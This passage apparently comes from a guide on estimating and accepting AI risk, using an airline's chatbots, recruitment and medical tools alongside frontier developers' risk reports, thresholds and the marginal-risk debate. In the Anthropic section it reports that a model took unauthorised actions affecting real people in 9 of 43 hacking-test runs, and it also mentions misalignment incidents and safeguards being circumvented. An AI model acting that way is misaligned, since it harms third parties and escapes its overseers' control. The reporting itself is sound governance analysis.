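The rare failure almost doubles the mean but leaves the median unchanged. A director who saw only the mean of C$82,000 might expect to lose roughly that much each year. In most years the loss would be much smaller, and about once in 50 years it would be more than 20 times as large. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile barely reflects the failure, because it happens in only 2% of years. The board should see the mean, the range and a description of the worst plausible event.

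The simulation can also help the airline decide what to investigate next. If tests established that exactly 600 wrong answers would reach customers, the 90% range for the cost of ordinary mistakes would still run from C$12,000 to C$192,000. If the airline instead knew that each mistake cost C$80 on average, the range would be only C$16,000 to C$48,000. Better cost data would therefore narrow the estimate of losses more than further testing would, but staff still have to test the reviewer because the limit applies to the number of mistakes.

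The result is only as accurate as the inputs. The 2% is somebody's judgement, and running the simulation a million times would not make that estimate more accurate. The airline would also need a separate simulation of its own loss.

### Adding up systems that share a supplier

Suppose the airline has ten AI systems, and each has a 5% chance a year of a failure that costs C$200,000. The mean total loss is C$100,000 a year whether or not the failures are related, because the mean of a total is always the sum of the means. But the chance of a very bad year depends on what the systems have in common.

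If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten systems fail in the same year is about one in 10 trillion. But all ten use the same supplier's model. If one percentage point of each system's 5% comes from a bad update to that model, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together and cost the airline C$2 million, even though each system's own risk assessment would be unchanged.

To include a shared supplier in a simulation, the analyst first simulates whether the supplier releases a bad update in each year, then works out which systems fail. Simulating each system separately and adding up the results would miss that one bad update can make several systems fail together. The supplier field in the inventory shows which systems to group, but two suppliers may also license the same underlying model, so the airline has to ask them which models they use.

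Each of the ten owners might reasonably accept the risk from one system without anyone noticing the total. Someone therefore needs to estimate the risk for the whole airline. Matrix scores don't help here, because ten amber ratings can't be added up into a meaningful total.

### Scenario models and expert estimates

Analysts can't count past cases to measure the chance that a chatbot will help someone carry out a biological attack. For harms like this, they describe how the harm could happen, split the path into steps and estimate the probability of each. The nuclear industry uses event trees, which follow the possible consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends similar models for frontier AI.

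If a path has three steps with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, the chance of completing it is 0.1%. That figure is correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. A group skilled enough to complete the first step may be much more likely than an average group to complete the second.

The estimates often come from experts. In a Delphi survey, experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Campos and colleagues suggest asking which cybersecurity task a language model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by 10 percentage points. The answer links a test result to a harm outside the laboratory.

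In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, biology and biosecurity experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, the estimate fell to 0.4%. By these estimates, AI added 1.2 percentage points of risk without those controls and 0.1 with them.

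Most of these experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests done alongside the study indicated that a model already had. Someone who relied on their forecast would have used the 0.3% estimate when, by the experts' own reasoning, the 1.5% estimate applied. Their estimate of how much the controls would help may still be useful, because it doesn't depend on the date.

SaferAI, the organisation where Campos works, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. The researchers linked AI models' scores on hacking tests to the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They then ran simulations to combine the estimates. Some estimates came from human experts in a Delphi survey and others from language models acting as experts. Asking a language model is much cheaper, but copies of the same model don't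 give independent opinions and may all make the same mistake.

These methods also need tests that can still distinguish between models. In its August 2026 risk report, which covered an unreleased model called Model 2, Anthropic said it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A scenario model that relied on those tests would give the same risk estimate for a more capable model.

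The way analysts combine the experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. If five experts estimate a yearly risk of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.5% but the mean is about 2.4%. The mean depends mostly on one expert's estimate, and that expert may be badly wrong or may know something the others don't. A board should see all five answers and the reasons for the 10% estimate.

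*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the lack of stable scientific consensus as one reason these risks are hard to manage. For now, scenario models are probably more useful for comparing controls than for establishing the absolute level of risk. If experts overestimate the number of attackers tenfold, every total will be ten times too high, but the best control may still rank first.

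### What "low" means in a risk report

A company that can't defend a number may use words instead. Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it gives its overall ratings in words. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk from misaligned models as very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating stayed at "very low" despite the increase because the term covers such a wide range.

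Mistakes in ratings given in words are also easy to overlook. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", but the detailed section rated it "very low". Someone would probably have noticed the mismatch sooner if the two passages had given 1% and 0.1%.

In the August report, the risk from each kind of misalignment is a product:

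probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that protections fail to prevent

Anthropic did not put numbers into this formula. Its main judgements were:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would protections prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, in many situations | A severe form is very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
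| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low expected harm from a severe form | Likely |

Readers can't multiply these words reliably. For the second row, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance of misalignment that the protections fail to contain. Another might choose 10% and 50%, which leaves 5%, about 17 times as much. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted the probability words in UN climate reports quite differently from how the reports' writers meant them, even when they had the official definitions. The researchers recommended printing numbers next to the words.

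In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It believed its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because its uncertainty had increased, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Besides the three hacking incidents in the report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth, which the company's first search had missed. It happened in January, before Anthropic rated the risk as very low in February. A later search, which started with 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as severe or worse.

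Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the UK AISI exercise. That is 21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%. But the testers had deliberately provided internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases were off. The result is better evidence of the inherent risk in hacking exercises than of the residual risk to ordinary users.

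A company can be right to raise a risk rating because it has become less certain of its safety argument, even if the argument itself hasn't changed. Suppose a company believes the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if its argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. If the company is 99.9% sure of the argument, the overall chance is about 1.1 in 10,000. If new incidents reduce its confidence to 95%, the chance rises to about 6 in 10,000. The increase comes from the greater chance that the company has misunderstood its models.

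Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that the uncertainty justified at least "low" and was inclined to say "medium". He noted that the ratings have no strict definitions. He also saw a problem with Anthropic's belief that the evidence might still support "very low". Anthropic had rated one part of the total risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". If the ratings mean the same thing throughout the report, the total can't be lower than one of its parts.

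A board also can't tell from a one-word rating whether the risk has grown or the evidence has become weaker. Anthropic explained the new rating in the text, but a director who saw only the rating might ask for stronger safeguards when it was more urgent to find out what earlier searches had missed. A better summary would give a numerical range for the risk, however wide, and state separately how confident the company is and what has changed since the last report.

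### What insurers' prices and exclusions add

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so its price is a useful check on a company's own estimate. Suppose an insurer offers to cover up to C$1 million a year in claims over wrong answers from the airline's travel assistant, for an annual premium of C$50,000. If the insurer expects to pay out 60% of its premiums, the price implies average claims of C$30,000 a year. If the airline estimated C$5,000, it should ask what the insurer knows or is worried about.

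The insurer's price is an incomplete estimate of the residual risk because it leaves out losses to customers who never claim and any losses above the C$1 million limit. The insurer may also charge more because it has few past claims to learn from, or less because it wants to win business. It may have based its price on the airline's own test results, in which case the two estimates are not independent.

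The definition of a covered loss matters too. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than initially expected. If the travel assistant kept making mistakes at the rate the insurer had expected, such a policy might pay nothing. Its price would mainly reflect the risk of the assistant getting worse.

Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from the data company Verisk has allowed US insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company,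 but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

An insurer may therefore exclude the airline's chatbot without considering it dangerous, because it worries that thousands of its customers use the same model. This is the airline's shared-supplier problem on a much larger scale. The airline should ask its broker for the reason, since it can fix problems such as weak test results or missing logs. If the reason is the shared model, better testing of one chatbot won't change the insurer's decision, and the airline has to plan to cover the loss itself.

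## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Even with a good estimate of the remaining risk, the airline needs an acceptance criterion to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Most criteria follow one of five rules.

| Rule | The remaining risk is acceptable if | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | It is below a set number | Workplace safety, nuclear power, aviation |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth | British health and safety law |
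| No worse than before | The new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces | European transport |
| Benefit against risk | The benefits outweigh it | Medical devices |
| Marginal risk | The system adds little to the risk that would exist without it | Frontier AI |

### One medical tool under five rules

These rules can lead to different decisions about the same system, such as the airline's in-flight medical tool. Suppose records from all the airlines that use the tool show that its bad advice contributes to 2 deaths per 10,000 uses, even though a doctor on the ground checks every suggestion. Each year, this airline carries 3 million passengers and uses the tool 60 times.

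In 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published guideline limits for a person's yearly risk of death. It considered a risk above 1 in 1,000 intolerable for workers and a risk above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for the public. It considered a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both groups. A stricter limit for the public makes sense, because people who live near a chemical plant aren't paid to accept the danger and can do little to control it.

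Whether the medical tool meets the public limit depends on whose risk the airline counts. The tool's bad advice would contribute to 0.012 deaths a year, or one every 83 years. Averaged over 3 million passengers, that is a risk of 1 in 250 million each, far below the broadly acceptable level. But a passenger who falls ill and gets the tool's advice faces a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. The airline should use the 1 in 5,000 figure, because averaging over millions of healthy passengers would make almost any medical tool look safe.

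A fixed limit is also hard to check when the harm is rare. To rule out a death rate of 1 in 10,000, the airline would need about 30,000 uses without a death, which would take 500 years. US aviation has an even stricter limit. As Ziosi and colleagues note, failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure by calculating from the failure rates of individual parts, but nobody can yet do the same for a language model's medical advice.

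Between HSE's intolerable and broadly acceptable levels, an organisation has to keep reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. It can stop only when the cost of the next improvement would be grossly out of proportion to the harm prevented. Suppose a second doctor could check every suggestion for C$300 a time, or C$18,000 a year, and would halve the deaths from bad advice, preventing 0.006 deaths a year. If the airline values preventing a death at C$8 million, that reduction is worth C$48,000 a year. The tool therefore fails this test until the airline pays for the second doctor. Video links on every aircraft might cost C$3 million a year and prevent another 0.002 deaths, worth C$16,000. The airline could reasonably refuse, since the links would cost almost 190 times the value of the deaths prevented.

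This rule makes companies adopt cheap improvements even when the risk is already fairly low. Its weakness is that the company usually calculates the costs and benefits itself, and nobody has set the ratio of cost to benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

The rule that a new system must be no worse than the old one needs only a comparison. In European transport, people know it by the French abbreviation GAMAB, for "globally at least as good". Before the airline had the tool, crews used a printed manual and a doctor's advice by radio, and bad advice contributed to 5 deaths per 10,000 emergencies. The tool is clearly better on average, but the average could hide a problem:

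| Emergencies | Deaths from bad advice, old method | Deaths from bad advice, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 adults | 45 | 10 |
| 10,000 children | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 20 |

The tool cuts total deaths by 60% but doubles the number of children who die. It would pass under some versions of the rule, which accept an increase in one risk if other risks fall by at least as much. But the airline can reduce the total further, to 15, by using the tool for adults and the old method for children.

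With a medical device, the same patient usually gets both the benefit and the risk, so it makes sense to compare them directly. Suppose a tool saves 12 lives per 10,000 uses by speeding up treatment but causes 2 deaths through bad advice. A rigid limit of 1 death per 10,000 uses would ban it, even though it saves far more people than it kills. The comparison can also show when to stop adding safeguards. If the tool refused to answer whenever it was unsure, it might prevent 1 of the 2 deaths but fail to save 3 of the 12 lives, so 2 more people would die overall.

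The comparison works less well when some people get the benefit and others bear the risk. The recruitment tool saves the airline money, while the applicants it wrongly rejects lose a chance of a job. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to very uncertain, safety-critical decisions and to harms that nobody can quantify.

Marginal risk depends on what would happen without the system. If the airline withdrew the medical tool, crews might ask general chatbots on their phones, whose bad advice contributes to 6 deaths per 10,000 emergencies. By that standard, even a tool that contributed to 5 deaths per 10,000 would be an improvement. But if phone chatbots improved until their advice contributed to only 1 death per 10,000, the standard would become stricter and the unchanged medical tool would no longer be acceptable.

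The airline should compare the medical tool's benefits with its risks for each group of patients, then make every reasonably practicable improvement. It should start with a fixed limit on risk for any system that puts bystanders at risk without helping them.

### From an appetite statement to a limit

The airline derived its limit of 4 wrong refund answers per 1,000 from a much vaguer statement by its board, which said it would accept small, correctable mistakes but did not want customers to lose money through them. No useful chatbot can guarantee that no customer will lose money, so the board has to decide how many affected customers it would accept.

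With 50,000 refund questions a year, an error rate of 1 per 1,000 means 50 wrong answers, which would cost five customers C$650 each. Call-centre staff get 5 per 1,000 wrong, so they would mislead 25 customers into losing money if they answered the same questions. The board decides that the chatbot must do better than the staff and sets the limit at 20 customers a year, or 4 wrong answers per 1,000. The complaints team confirms that it could find and repay 20 people within 30 days, so the mistakes could be corrected.

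A limit of 10 per 1,000 would let 50 customers lose money, twice as many as with the call centre. A limit of 2 would reduce the number who lose money from 20 to 10. But the improved chatbot gets about 2 per 1,000 wrong, so the airline would need more controls to show that the chatbot was reliably below that limit. If these controls cost C$60,000 a year and saved customers C$6,500, the board could reasonably decide that faster repayments would be a better use of the money. Another board might choose a limit of 3, but it should be able to explain why in the same way.

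As well as limiting the error rate, the airline should set a yearly maximum of 20 customers who lose money, because a chatbot at the error-rate limit would cost 40 customers money instead of 20 if the number of refund questions doubled. It also needs a limit for each important group, because the overall rate could be below 4 while one group faced an error rate as high as bereaved travellers did in the early test.

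The airline can turn other broad statements into limits in the same way:

| What the board says | What staff measure | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Automated mistakes should be small and correctable | Wrong refund answers, customers out of pocket and time to repay them | 4 per 1,000 overall and 8 for any group; 20 customers a year; 30 days |
| Hiring software must treat applicants fairly | The lower selection rate divided by the higher, for each pair of groups | At least 0.8, with an explanation for anything below 0.9 |
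| Technology must not make medical emergencies more dangerous | Deaths and serious injuries to which the tool's advice contributed | No group worse off than with the old method; one case triggers an investigation |

The figures in the last column are choices, and people outside the airline might disagree with them. Their objections would be much more useful than objections to a statement that the airline has "a low appetite for customer harm".

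### Why the limit should come before the results

Suppose the airline tests the chatbot before setting a limit and finds 5 wrong answers per 1,000. The head of customer service can point out that this is as good as the call centre. If the test finds 8, someone might argue that few customers act on a wrong answer, and if it finds 12, that the chatbot saves everyone a long wait on the phone. These are all sensible points, but together they could justify almost any result.

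Choosing the measure afterwards causes the same problem. The team could count only answers that cost a customer money, leave out badly worded questions, or give credit for an answer that linked to the right page. If a bad chatbot has an independent 5% chance of passing under each of three definitions, it has a 14% chance of passing under at least one. The airline therefore needs to settle the limit, the definition of an error and the sample size before anyone sees the results. The EU AI Act similarly requires suppliers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probability thresholds defined beforehand.

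A board can still change a limit when it learns something new. If it finds out that misled customers are missing rent payments, for example, it shouldn't keep the old limit just to be consistent. But it should record the reason for the change and report the latest result against both the old and new limits, so that readers can see whether the change turned a fail into a pass.

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research while its models were getting closer to it. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this and a higher threshold with a single one, for a model that could fit two years of past AI progress into one year, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By August, it had updated that threshold too, along with the one for new chemical and biological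 weapons. Anthropic publishes each version of the policy with the changes marked, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed a threshold because it had found a better measure or because the old one had become inconvenient.

### Risk to the company and risk to other people

A company can easily withstand a risk that is unacceptable for the people who bear it. One established way to set a limit is to work out an organisation's risk-bearing capacity, meaning how much risk it can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This is useful for deciding how much cash to keep, but not for deciding how many customers an airline may mislead, since a large airline could survive giving thousands of wrong answers about refunds.

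In the earlier example of the recruitment tool, the top 500 contained 300 men and 200 women, although equal numbers had applied. If the two groups are equally qualified, about 50 women miss out on a place they should have had. Suppose the tool saves the airline C$400,000 a year in recruiters' time and the airline expects to pay C$30,000 in legal claims. The tool looks like a good deal for the airline because most of the women will never find out what happened and those who do may not sue, so the low legal cost doesn't show that the harm is small.

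The airline should therefore set separate limits for its own losses and for harm to other people, and a system should meet both. Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on whether the people exposed to it agreed to it, whether they benefit, and whether the airline can put the harm right. The airline can refund a customer who loses C$650, but it cannot compensate a passenger who dies. Insurance can reduce the airline's own loss in either case without making anyone safer.

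### "Judged acceptable" in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system, such as the recruitment tool, to reduce the risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify what measure to use, and in most cases the supplier makes the judgement itself.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in any of the official documents, from the original impact assessment to the recent guidelines. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not explain how to combine them. Harm includes damage to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and this damage is much harder to rate on a scale than injuries are.

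The择 method a supplier uses to score risks can decide the result. Suppose the supplier rates unfair rejection as 4 out of 5 for severity, estimates that it happens to 1% of applicants, and multiplies the two to get 0.04. A user-interface fault with a severity of 1 that affects half of applicants scores 0.5, so it ranks far above unfair rejection. If the supplier ranks by severity first, the order is reversed. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. They warn that suppliers who can choose their own method may engage in "risk hacking", picking the calculation that gives their system a low risk to avoid stricter rules.

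European standards bodies are drafting a standard to help suppliers meet Article 9. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires suppliers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It has separate processes for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Suppliers must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a supplier whose tool was far more biased than its competitors' would struggle to defend a loose limit on bias.

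CEN-CENELEC states that the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", and covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A supplier could not use it to justify a biased hiring tool by arguing that lawsuits were unlikely. But two suppliers could both follow the process and set very different limits on acceptable risk, so the airline needs to see the supplier's criteria, not just a statement that it has some.

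As with NIST's framework, no single number could suit every use, but somebody could still set levels for each one.

### "As far as possible" or "reasonable"

European lawmakers negotiating the AI Act disagreed about how hard suppliers must try to reduce risks. The Commission's draft required suppliers to reduce them "as far as possible", while the European Parliament wanted the test to depend partly on what was reasonable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) supported the Parliament's position in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, partly because of what had happened with medical devices.

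The Commission had taken the phrase "as far as possible" from EU rules on medical devices. The current version of those rules explains that suppliers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. The draft AI Act left out that explanation. The Commission had interpreted the phrase strictly before. In 2010, it objected to a medical device standard that treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable". A later European version of the standard made clear that suppliers could not take economic considerations into account.

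The bodies that certified devices then said they were unsure when a supplier could stop reducing risk and sell its product. Some consultants advised companies to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a very strict rule can make decisions less honest, because companies still consider costs but hide it. If the law instead requires companies to do what is reasonable, they have to explain their choices, and other people can challenge them.

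The main objection to a "reasonable" standard is that it gives companies an excuse, because a supplier can always claim that a safeguard is too expensive. Cost is also a particularly poor reason for discriminating against people. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that deciding what is reasonable is a value judgement, so they want detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected.

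The final Act uses parts of both approaches. Suppliers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development, but Article 9 covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This leaves plenty of room for argument. For example, having three people read every application is technically feasible, but it would leave little reason to buy the tool.

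On balance, the case for "reasonable" is stronger, provided that the supplier has to show its calculations. If a supplier writes that a second bias test would cost €20,000 and help about 50 applicants, a regulator can tell it to pay for the test. The regulator has to work out what the supplier decided not to do if the supplier writes only that it has reduced the risk as far as possible.

### The acceptance decision for the most capable models

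The EU's code of practice sets out how companies that sign it must decide whether the systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models are acceptable. For each risk, a company must define measurable tiers based mainly on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. It must explain how its criteria keep the risk acceptable, then judge the risks both individually and together. It may go ahead only if they are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

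The company must also leave a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release without extra protection once it can complete 50% of a set of tasks relevant to biological weapons. If better software around the model might later add 10 percentage points, the developer should act at 40% or lower. Many companies' safety policies leave out such a margin.

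The code goes further than Article 9 because it requires a stated criterion, a margin and a decision not to proceed if the risk is too high. But the company chooses the criterion, so its tiers could be measurable and still start at a level most people would consider reckless.

These tiers are a kind of capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has to take particular measures. Developers use them because they can test what a model can do today but can't measure the rate of catastrophes that haven't happened. However, ability is only part of the risk. A model that can help design a dangerous virus is much riskier as a free download than on a locked computer used by ten vetted scientists, although its test scores are the same in both cases. Thresholds are also poorly suited to harms such as discrimination, which depend heavily on how people use a model.

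Companies also attach different consequences to crossing their thresholds. Under Meta's 2025 framework, crossing some thresholds would stop development, while OpenAI and Anthropic used theirs to decide which safeguards to add. A director who hears that a model is "below the threshold" therefore needs to know what the company would have done if the model had been above it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how complicated a threshold can be. A model meets the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company can also meet it if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the speed means making two years' normal progress in one, so a combined measure of computing power and efficiency that normally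 grows 9-fold in a year would have to grow 81-fold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model had not met the threshold, although the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected progress, but some of Anthropic's duties apply only when a particular model crosses the threshold.

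Crossing the threshold does not by itself make the risk unacceptable under the policy. Anthropic has committed to measures such as ambitious security research and detailed monitoring of its own AI development. It also recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that users, thieves, staff and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. However, it does not promise to meet that recommendation regardless of what its competitors do.

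### How 12 companies state their tolerance

A capability threshold is easier to judge if the company has also stated the level of risk it aims to stay below. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

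On defining a risk tolerance, Meta had the highest score at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or documented how it had set one. Some had defined the harm they wanted to avoid:

| Company | Stated harm | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | A probability, and any tolerance for loss of control |
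| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A probability |
| Meta | Named catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | A probability |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | Definitions of both terms |

xAI's policy to prevent more than 100 deaths could mean that it accepts a 1% chance of that happening each year or a chance of 1 in a million. These are very different policies, and readers can't tell which one applies. The measures for safeguards were just as vague. No company set a numerical limit, such as the maximum share of attempts to get past its safety rules that could succeed.

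The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which helped develop the framework behind the criteria, and their scoring involved judgement. They assessed companies' written policies rather than their practices, and some policies have changed since. But the documents gave no probabilities, and stricter or more lenient scoring would not change that.

Companies could reasonably reply that nobody can measure such small probabilities. They should then give a range and explain the uncertainty, but still state how much risk they will tolerate. A company can set a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, before it knows how to prove that it is below that limit. If it then can't show that it is below the limit, its board will at least know that it is approving a model without that evidence.

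### The dispute over marginal risk

Until 2026, Anthropic had an absolute standard, stated in words. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many people took this as a promise to pause if the company could not make its models safe enough.

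The promise always had an exception. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the absolute commitment and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

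Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers acted carefully, but a developer that does so alone loses out. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

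The old policy also gave Anthropic a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop work. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a risk is high and still continue, so it should find it easier to be honest.

Anthropic now publishes an estimate of the absolute risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors', describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board must approve the report.

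Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, first reacted badly to the change but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections. Still, they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments, while a report in which the company admits to a high risk and then justifies the release may get much less attention.

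The strongest objection to judging models by their marginal risk is that every developer can use the same argument. Suppose two companies have models that could each give a terrorist the same dangerous help, creating a 1% yearly chance of an attack. If either company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use the other one, so each can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. But if both withdrew their models, the 1% risk would disappear.

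The total can also rise through a series of small steps. If each new model raises the existing risk by a tenth, no single increase looks large, but after 20 releases the total is almost seven times as high. A yearly risk of 0.1% would become nearly 0.7%. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem. It gets worse if companies use different baselines, such as human experts, their own last model or a competitor's. Other companies besides Anthropic make such comparisons. Stelling and colleagues found a clause like Anthropic's in OpenAI's policy, and Meta planned to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

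Both sides can accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about what would happen if one company stopped. If its competitors would continue at the same speed with weaker safeguards, a pause might do little good and could do harm. If a pause would slow them down, persuade governments to act or deprive them of ideas to copy, then the marginal-risk argument leaves out the pause's most important effects. Nobody has tested this, and a company that earns billions from its models has an obvious interest in believing that stopping would be useless. The company should therefore have to provide evidence about its competitors, and directors should not accept the argument just because it is logically possible.

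Anthropic has kept a stricter commitment for one situation. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This follows from its reasoning, since a company with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken. But leading companies rarely have clear evidence that their competitors are far behind, so the commitment may never apply.

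A fixed baseline would remove part of the problem. Anthropic already uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Later models from competitors can't make that comparison easier to pass. But a fixed baseline doesn't limit total risk. To do that, somebody has to set a ceiling that covers every developer.

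The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures for all aircraft manufacturers in the US, so none can excuse a dangerous aircraft by pointing to a competitor's. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum total risk and divide it among developers. If the maximum were 1 in 1,000 a year and there were five developers, each might be allowed 1 in 5,000. The risk estimates would be rough, but no developer could use another's risk to justify its own.

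Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. Its chief executive has since proposed principles for AI legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Until developers are required to do so, a board that receives a marginal-risk argument should also ask for an estimate of the absolute risk, and decide in advance what level of risk would make the company stop even if its competitors did not.

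## The indicators, reports and legal duties of boards

A risk limit does little good unless directors regularly learn which systems exceed it. For each important system, they need to see the limit next to the latest estimate of the risk, along with the estimate's uncertainty and any change since the last report. They also need to know who is responsible and what that person will do if the risk is too high.

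Directors shouldn't leave managers to decide what goes into these reports. The Financial Reporting Council writes the governance code for companies listed in the UK. Its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) suggests that boards agree on the source, format and frequency of the information they receive, and make sure they can understand and challenge the assumptions behind it.

### A one-page report for the airline

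Suppose the airline has 40 AI systems, 16 of them in the medium or high tier. Its risk team could report on those 16 every quarter, using seven key risk indicators. After an amber result, the owner must explain the cause to the board's risk committee and propose a remedy. A red result triggers the action in the last column immediately, without waiting for a meeting.

| Indicator | Definition | Amber | Red | Owner | Action after a red result |
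|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems outside tolerance | Systems that exceed any of their limits or have no current estimate | One medium-tier system | One high-tier or two medium-tier systems | Chief risk officer | Restrict or suspend them within 24 hours |
| Customers out of pocket | Estimated number a year who lose money through wrong refund answers | Upper bound above 20 | Best estimate above 20 | Head of customer service | Stop refund answers and trace the customers |
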